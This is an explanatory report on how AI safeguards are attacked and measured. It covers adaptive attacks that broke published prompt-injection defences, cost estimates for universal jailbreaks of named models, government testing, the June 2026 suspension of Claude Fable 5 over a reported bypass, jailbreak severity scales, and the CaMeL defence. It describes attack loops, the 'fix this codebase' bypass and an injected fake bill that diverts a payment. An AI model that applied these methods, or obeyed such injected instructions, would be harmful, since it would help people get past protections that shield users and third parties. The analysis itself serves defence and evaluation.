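Nasr and colleagues collected 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Developers of such defences commonly try a fixed collection of old attacks, or run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues picked, for each defence, the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it. All their attacks repeat the same four steps:

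1. *Propose* some candidate attacks.
2. *Score* each one by trying it on the defended system and measuring how close it comes to the goal.
3. *Select* the most promising.
4. *Update* the way of making proposals, using what the scores revealed.

The attacks differ mainly in who or what proposes each attempt. Gradient methods use the target model's internal values to calculate which wording changes should help. The researchers found these methods unreliable for text and tried them on only one defence. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, receives the replies and scores, and has its parameters adjusted towards whatever worked. This attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target. In the search method, a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, and a second model grades and comments on the results.

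People were the fourth source of proposals. More than 500 took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and together they beat every challenge.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
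| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by computer search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | all cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | above 90% each |
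| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | all cases tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other defences are meant to stop prompt injections. The researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't rank them. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack program can also learn to fool the program that scores it.

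The clearest comparison between static and adaptive tests comes from two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. On AgentDojo, the test environment with the banking tasks, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Both defences draw the model's attention to the user's task, which doesn't help if the injected instructions look like part of that task.

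The three defences that rely on training failed in much the same way as KataGo did after its developers trained it on the ring attack. The models had learned to resist the attacks in the training set, but the attackers found others. In image recognition, training has produced real robustness only when developers generated new attacks during training, and only against those kinds of attack.

The filters did slightly better, but the search program received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a real attacker may not. Human participants had less feedback and still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting. Many of the texts that got through look harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

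Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew its design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the data it read must have caused them. An attack program that knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of the design, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it found injections that took effect only in the real run.

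On a selected set of challenges, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Because a success by any one of several hundred people counted, this doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program.

Nasr and colleagues draw a strict standard from these results: a defence that fails against any adaptive version of the loop isn't robust. The reverse doesn't hold. Testers who try hard and fail have only failed to show that the defence is broken. (Another approach, CaMeL, restricts what untrusted data can make an agent do, so it doesn't need to recognise attacks.)

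### The same models on fixed and adaptive tests

The gap also appears in commercial models. *aiXamine* (2026), a system for testing language models, compared these models' resistance to known jailbreaks with their resistance to PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps revising its prompts to another. A score of 100 means no attack worked.

| Model | Known jailbreaks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
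| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |

On the known jailbreaks, Grok 4.1 looks as safe as Claude 4.5. Someone who compared them only on that column would miss the 58-point gap in the next. A high score on PAIR doesn't prove robustness either. PAIR adapts its wording to the replies it gets, but nobody designed it to beat the safeguards of Qwen or any other particular model. Many of the 12 defences had also withstood general-purpose attacks of this kind before somebody tailored an attack to them.

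### Sixty-seven techniques and 360 harmful goals

In 2023, the research institute FAR.AI doubted whether any machine-learning system had withstood a serious attack. It has since tried to estimate the cost of breaking the leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

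The testers were looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. These matter because building a weapon takes many forbidden answers, and a one-off success may give an attacker only one. Every study sets its own threshold for "universal". Here, a jailbreak had to work on at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%) in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

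The attacks came from 67 known techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques carry the harmful request, and others disguise it, add supporting text or follow up on the first answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

Testing all 1,500 combinations on every goal and model would have been too expensive, so the team screened them in three rounds. A combination first had to work on 4 of 8 goals in a domain, then on half of 24 new goals, and finally on 75% of all 72. A program graded the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful content.

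| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal in at least one domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks nearly always did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak spots more reliably.

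These tests are still static. Timm and colleagues excluded "dynamic" attacks, which are revised in response to the target, because running a separate search for so many goals would cost too much. They acknowledge that dynamic attacks are especially effective against the best-defended models, so they present their test as a minimum standard. A model that passes may still be easy to break in some other way, but failing shows that it lacks protection competitors already have.

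### What a jailbreak costs

Dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost for an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

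> cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Each combination that passes is then tested on 103 requests, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The calculation also allows for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

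| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

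The prices depend a good deal on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, compared with $206 in the table. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay $954. The models ranked the same under every variation the team tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures, which all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

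The grading program is another source of error. In a sample that people also graded, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes evenly, an attack that worked on every biology goal would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably aren't that even, since the program registered ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the misses make its finding of none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weaker evidence that none exist. There was no sign of the same problem with the better-defended companies, as people found no real jailbreaks in 200 sampled answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

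### What a failed search can rule out

The figure of $14,200 comes from the rule of three. After 1,000 random combinations without a universal jailbreak, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations are universal. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 333 combinations on average to find one. At $40 per test, the expected cost would be about $13,300.

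This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations were universal, an attacker with only enough money to test 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one. The true average cost could also be far above the bound. Grok 4.5 in biology and Claude Fable 5 in every domain have the same entry in the table, though one might cost $15,000 to break and the other $1 million.

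Most importantly, the bound applies only to an attacker who combines these 67 techniques at random, because the random sample doesn't represent other kinds of attack. The expert's 500 failures against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't give a similar bound either, because the expert didn't choose the combinations at random.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, did find universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before release, so FAR.AI tested a somewhat different system. The institute still expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

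The same happened with GPT-5.5, the previous model. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak, but the institute had developed one in six hours of expert work, and it succeeded on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. Even at $1,000 an hour, that work would cost $6,000, less than half of $14,200. Here too, OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test. The institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration error.

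### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute has for several years measured safeguards by how long experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

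The 40-fold increase is between two different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent developing it. The expert had to develop a new attack for the second system. The increase is still good news for the defenders, because the published attack was no longer enough.

When an expert breaks a safeguard, the effort they spent is only an upper bound on the effort required, because a quicker attack may exist. The same is true of the best known attack on a signature scheme such as HAWK.

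For the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI also supplied versions of its models without some of the guardrails and switched off particular protections on request. Such access helps testers find more flaws in the time they have, but it makes the time they take a poor estimate of what an outsider would need. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

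The testers also improve. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, reports that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. He also calls hours a "pretty rough metric". Seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 could therefore reflect better safeguards facing better attackers. The two figures also cover different domains, since the first is for biology and the second for cyber.

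### Why some harms are better protected

On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get past those against other harmful requests. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models.

Companies have put more work into safeguards against biological misuse than into safeguards against other kinds of misuse. A safety classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology may not flag a request for help with fraud or explosives. A company may also deploy its best safeguards on only some of its models.

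Some harms are also easier to separate from legitimate work. Few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a company can block nearly all such requests without annoying many customers. Cybersecurity is harder because the person looking for a flaw in a program may be its owner. OpenAI deliberately allows much of this work. On a test set of difficult cases, its full monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber ones.

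Longer tasks give the defender more chances to stop an attack. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would soon give up. If each exchange independently had a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance of getting through 50 in a row would be about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the attacker can reuse it at every step, so OpenAI's testing concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

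### Attacks found by machines

In early 2026, an automated attack described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, although classifier-based defences of this kind had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. AI systems have also begun to devise their own attack strategies. OpenAI trains one such system, GPT-Red, by having it play against the models it attacks.

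Defenders can run such searches too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none.

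That last result comes from a static test, since OpenAI tried the new safeguards against the attack that had prompted them. The institute's continued success against GPT-5.6 suggests that a new attack could still get through, and that 80 processor-years of automated search had missed attacks that experts with good access could find.

Later models resist jailbreaks better on their own. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who can keep trying cares less about the average refusal rate than about finding one jailbreak that works repeatedly.

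### An unlimited attacker or a high price

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on how much computation the attacker can use. OpenAI assumes that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model and wants them to take considerable time and effort to find.

Cryptographers also rely on attacks being impractical, and Nasr and colleagues accept this if an attack would need resources beyond current technology. The attacks here need far less. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme over an attack that still takes far too much computation to run, while a small criminal group could afford $14,200. However, cryptographers can usually make attacks harder by choosing a longer key, and nobody knows a comparable way to strengthen a language model's safeguards without blocking a great deal of legitimate work. A company that held itself to the unlimited standard could therefore probably not release a highly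 capable model at all.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards that make attacks harder are worth having even if some attackers still succeed, because they delay unprotected access to dangerous capabilities. A capability that only the best models have today will become cheaper to reproduce, and eventually somebody will offer it without safeguards. Good safeguards on the leading models give software makers time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare.

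The price of finding a jailbreak can be misleading, because only the first attacker has to pay it. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14.20 each. A company that runs the model on its own computers can block the jailbreak once it notices, and then somebody has to pay for a new search, so the protection depends as much on how fast the company notices as on the original price.

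An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can also try Grok 4.5, for which a universal jailbreak cost $58. For harms that both models could help with, the public's protection depends on the cheaper jailbreak, and Anthropic cannot make jailbreaking Grok 4.5 more expensive.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) after a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak had taken Claude Fable 5 off the market. The report proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it holds up over long tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can get it, as well as by its existence and price. It accepts that every model is vulnerable in principle but argues that companies can still make attacks rare. As evidence, it cites 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's improved defences.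 It also reports that the UK institute later developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

The unlimited standard suits a published technique, which other people may use for years in systems its inventors never see. For a particular model that a company runs and can repair, the price of breaking it is a more useful measure, but testers have to include adaptive attacks when they estimate it. FAR.AI's price leaves them out, which makes the best-defended models look more expensive to break than they are. FAR.AI's formula also counts only the charge for each request. The automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers triggered a relatively large number of warnings while it searched, and a company that reads those warnings together, instead of one conversation at a time, can close the account before the search succeeds. An attacker who has to keep opening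 new accounts would therefore pay more than the formula predicts.

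## Claude Fable 5: release, withdrawal and return in June 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it expected people to jailbreak the model. It planned to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to detect them quickly. Three days later, the US government acted on a report of a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers for 19 days.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software.

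The safeguards had to restrict strong hacking abilities. In one test, models try to turn Firefox browser crashes into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to run an attacker's code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, in 8.8%. The UK AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them.

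### The layers of protection

Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and also monitors every conversation with a probe, a small detector that runs on the model's internal activations. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model reviews it, and the decision to block depends on both results. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user receives a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that fewer than 5% of sessions involve such a switch.

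The classifiers don't always flag an attack immediately. On a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. That is early, but an attacker might still learn something before being flagged.

Staff also look for misuse after the fact. An attack spread over many requests may look harmless in each one, so analysts can recognise it only if they can still read the earlier requests. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

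Finally, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and called this extra blocking a *safety margin*. As an invented example, suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A loose setting might block 90 of them, along with 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. A strict setting might block 99 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50,000. The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic made the same kind of trade when it gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

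Because the classifiers block some harmless requests as a safety margin, someone can get past them and still obtain nothing dangerous. A wider margin keeps people further from dangerous material, but it also blocks more requests that they can try to get through, so it probably leads to more reports of jailbreaks.

### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was likely impossible, and that it wanted to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It came closest to specifying how much attack the safeguards should withstand in the system card, where it said it expected the classifiers to hold up "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

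The best-known version of the claim is in Anthropic's 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic wrote that governments, private organisations and its own teams had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, which the launch announcement defined as one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The company also wrote that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour or need new work for each new task.

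The system card gives a more mixed picture of the tests than the total number of hours does.

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | Answers to single questions within hours; parts of longer attacks about two days later |
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
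| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | One Firefox exploit, and narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | No harmful answers to single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks |

The launch announcement cited more than 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty, a competition that pays people for the flaws they find. Nearly all of these were against Opus 4.8. At the same pace, the 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 would amount to about 20 hours. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic listed these limits in the system card but not in the announcement.

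The automated attacker could rewind, or split a task into small pieces over as many as 400 turns. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its weaker models could usually complete, so the safeguards, rather than the difficulty of the tasks, caused the fall to 5%. This result is therefore better evidence than the static test of 30 public jailbreaks.

### How the UK institute's progress fits the claim

Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent. They could not yet get it to complete a long attack reliably, and they were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

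In the launch announcement, Anthropic claimed only that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak *on long agentic tasks*, and said that the institute had made progress towards one. The statement of 12 June left out both qualifications. It was still true by Anthropic's definition, since someone who can't finish a long attack doesn't have the equivalent of a model without safeguards. But it didn't tell readers that expert testers had made partial progress in about two days. Quartz (2026), for example, reported that no tester, including the institute, had found a universal jailbreak, and didn't mention the progress.

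The institute warned against treating its figure in hours as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Its result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the expectation that the classifiers would last several days.

### The directive of 12 June

Within days of the release, people were arguing about what counted as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports a hacker's claim to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt and Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak.

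A report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, had more serious consequences. The US government learned of it. According to the think tank CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also reported jailbreaks, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

The department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. No government had used these powers against an AI model before. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

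On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because Anthropic knew who was using it.

### What the bypass yielded

On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic had seen it uncover a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

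Anthropic then tried weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 also takes over after a block, so the bypass yielded nothing that the replacement model couldn't produce.

This is good evidence that the reported outputs were harmless, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its announcement doesn't describe the set-up. The weaker models may have received hints, which would matter because confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and somebody else might have got more from the same technique.

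Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure, too, comes from a static test. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra refusals. For customers who use the model mainly to write software, those refusals could easily outweigh the benefit of blocking something that Haiku 4.5 can do.

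### Whether a known bypass was reason enough

The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have to infer the officials' reasoning. CNAS reports that the administration spoke of a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials knew of one way past the safeguards but could not know how much it would let an attacker do. The safeguards restricted a model that wrote working Firefox exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8, and the UK institute's progress suggested that a broader jailbreak might be close. Waiting for proof of one could have allowed an attack with irreversible harm, such as the theft of a hospital's records, whereas the government could end a suspension after three weeks.

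That argument is a reason to act quickly, but not a reason to ban only foreign nationals. Such a ban would have left an American criminal free to use the same technique.

Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak should not force a company to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Every current model has narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all companies would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to rest on a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence. Its case is strong if the choice is between banning every model and accepting some narrow jailbreaks, but weaker if an official asks for a few days to find out whether a particular jailbreak is narrow.

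Outside experts gave each side some support. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Adam Gleave and his co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release. If even these testers have this trouble, officials had some reason not to let Anthropic alone judge its own safeguards.

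CNAS takes a position between the two and wants the government to have its own way of measuring how dangerous a jailbreak is. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. Depending on the result, the response could range from a repair to identity checks for users to cutting off public access. Under this process, the comparison with weaker models would have come before the order.

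### What had Anthropic promised?

By the end of June there was little disagreement that researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find some flaws and demonstrate one of them, but whether that broke a guarantee depends on what the guarantee was.

| Reading of the guarantee | Effect of the Amazon report |
|---|---|
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | Refuted, although Anthropic had never claimed this |
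| Nobody has found a way past them that works for most cyber tasks | Not refuted |
| Fable 5 gives attackers no help that other models wouldn't | Not refuted, if Anthropic's comparison is sound |

The officials acted as though the first reading were the one that mattered, while Anthropic defended the second and third.

Anthropic's wording had contributed to the confusion. It wrote in the launch announcement that Opus 4.8 would handle any request the classifiers found to be "related to cybersecurity". A reader could reasonably conclude that Fable 5 was not supposed to look for vulnerabilities at all, and that any it found was a failure. Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block only after the model's return.

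| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
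| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is a mistake |

By this list, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained is low-risk, a category in which some requests get through by design. The demonstration is harder to classify, because the same few lines of code could count as defensive work or as exploit development. Anthropic called the reported behaviour routine defensive work, but it lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. If Anthropic had published the list on 9 June, both sides could at least have argued about that one output instead of about whether the safeguards had failed.

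### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Together with the list, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or for a large speed-up of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
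- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets 0.

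The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic thereby concedes that narrow jailbreaks can be dangerous too, a point it played down in its public defence in June.

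A capability gain of 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would stop there. But if an assessor found even a slight gain, the other axes would count, and the technique might score as serious on two of them, because asking a model to fix code takes little skill and Anthropic had publicly described the trick in one sentence. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison with other models, which is the part outsiders find hardest to check.

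Anthropic's draft, unlike CNAS's proposal, has no axis for whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a long task, even though the company's claim about the UK institute's result depended on this.

Security specialists have long used a similar scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for scoring jailbreaks from two decades of experience with CVSS and two other methods of ranking flaws. A CVSS base score describes the flaw and doesn't change over time, whereas a jailbreak's score on Anthropic's scale can fall to zero even though the jailbreak still works as well as before.

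### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model that month to find it, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the capability gain would be 0 and the level would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

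Measuring harm this way makes sense because blocking something that anyone can get elsewhere hardly slows attackers but hinders defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them. In an earlier report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, likewise observed that capabilities considered advanced today may become common defensive practice.

But a moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger. Suppose each new model finds 10% more flaws than the best one before it. A jailbreak of any of these models adds little to what its predecessor already offers, so it gets a low score for capability gain. After ten such models, attackers can find 2.6 times as many flaws as at the start, though no single jailbreak has scored high. Also, once any one developer releases a capability without safeguards, it becomes part of the baseline, and jailbreaks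 that unlock it in other companies' models score lower, even if the release was a mistake.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic's draft already included all three criteria. A common scale can at least narrow a dispute between a company and a government to a particular score. In June, they would have disagreed about the score for capability gain, and they would still have needed someone they both trusted to run the weaker models on Amazon's examples.

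## CaMeL: protecting an AI agent by restricting what data can do

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke try to make a model resist hostile text, or to detect it before the model acts on it. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool a model, and limits what can happen as a result.

### A bill with instructions in it

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant, "Pay the electricity bill that came by email." The assistant searches the inbox and opens a message that an attacker has written to look like the bill. In it, the attacker asks for £86 to be paid to account 9902, which the attacker owns, and tells the assistant to forward all mail from the bank to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the assistant obeys, even though the user did nothing wrong and may never see the email.

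The attack is possible because the user's request and the email reach the model as one stream of text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) compares it to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of the input. Programmers solved this by setting the command's structure before adding the input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because database commands have a strict grammar. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

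### Two models and an interpreter

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the assistant into a *planner* and a *reader*. The planner receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. The reader processes the untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) showed that this leaves a gap, because a deceived reader can return the attacker's account number and the assistant will then send money to it. CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from.

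The planner first turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the electricity bill, it might look like this:

```
email = find_email("electricity bill")
bill  = ask_reader("Find the amount and the account number", email)
send_money(bill.amount, bill.account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner. It also attaches tags that record where the email came from and who may read it.
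2. It passes the email to the reader, which returns an amount and an account number. Both values inherit the email's tags.
3. Before it sends any money, it runs a policy, a short function that somebody wrote in advance. The policy receives the name of the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the action. Suppose that it allows payments only to accounts the user has saved. Account 9902 isn't one of them, so the interpreter stops or asks the user.

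### What holds if the reader is deceived

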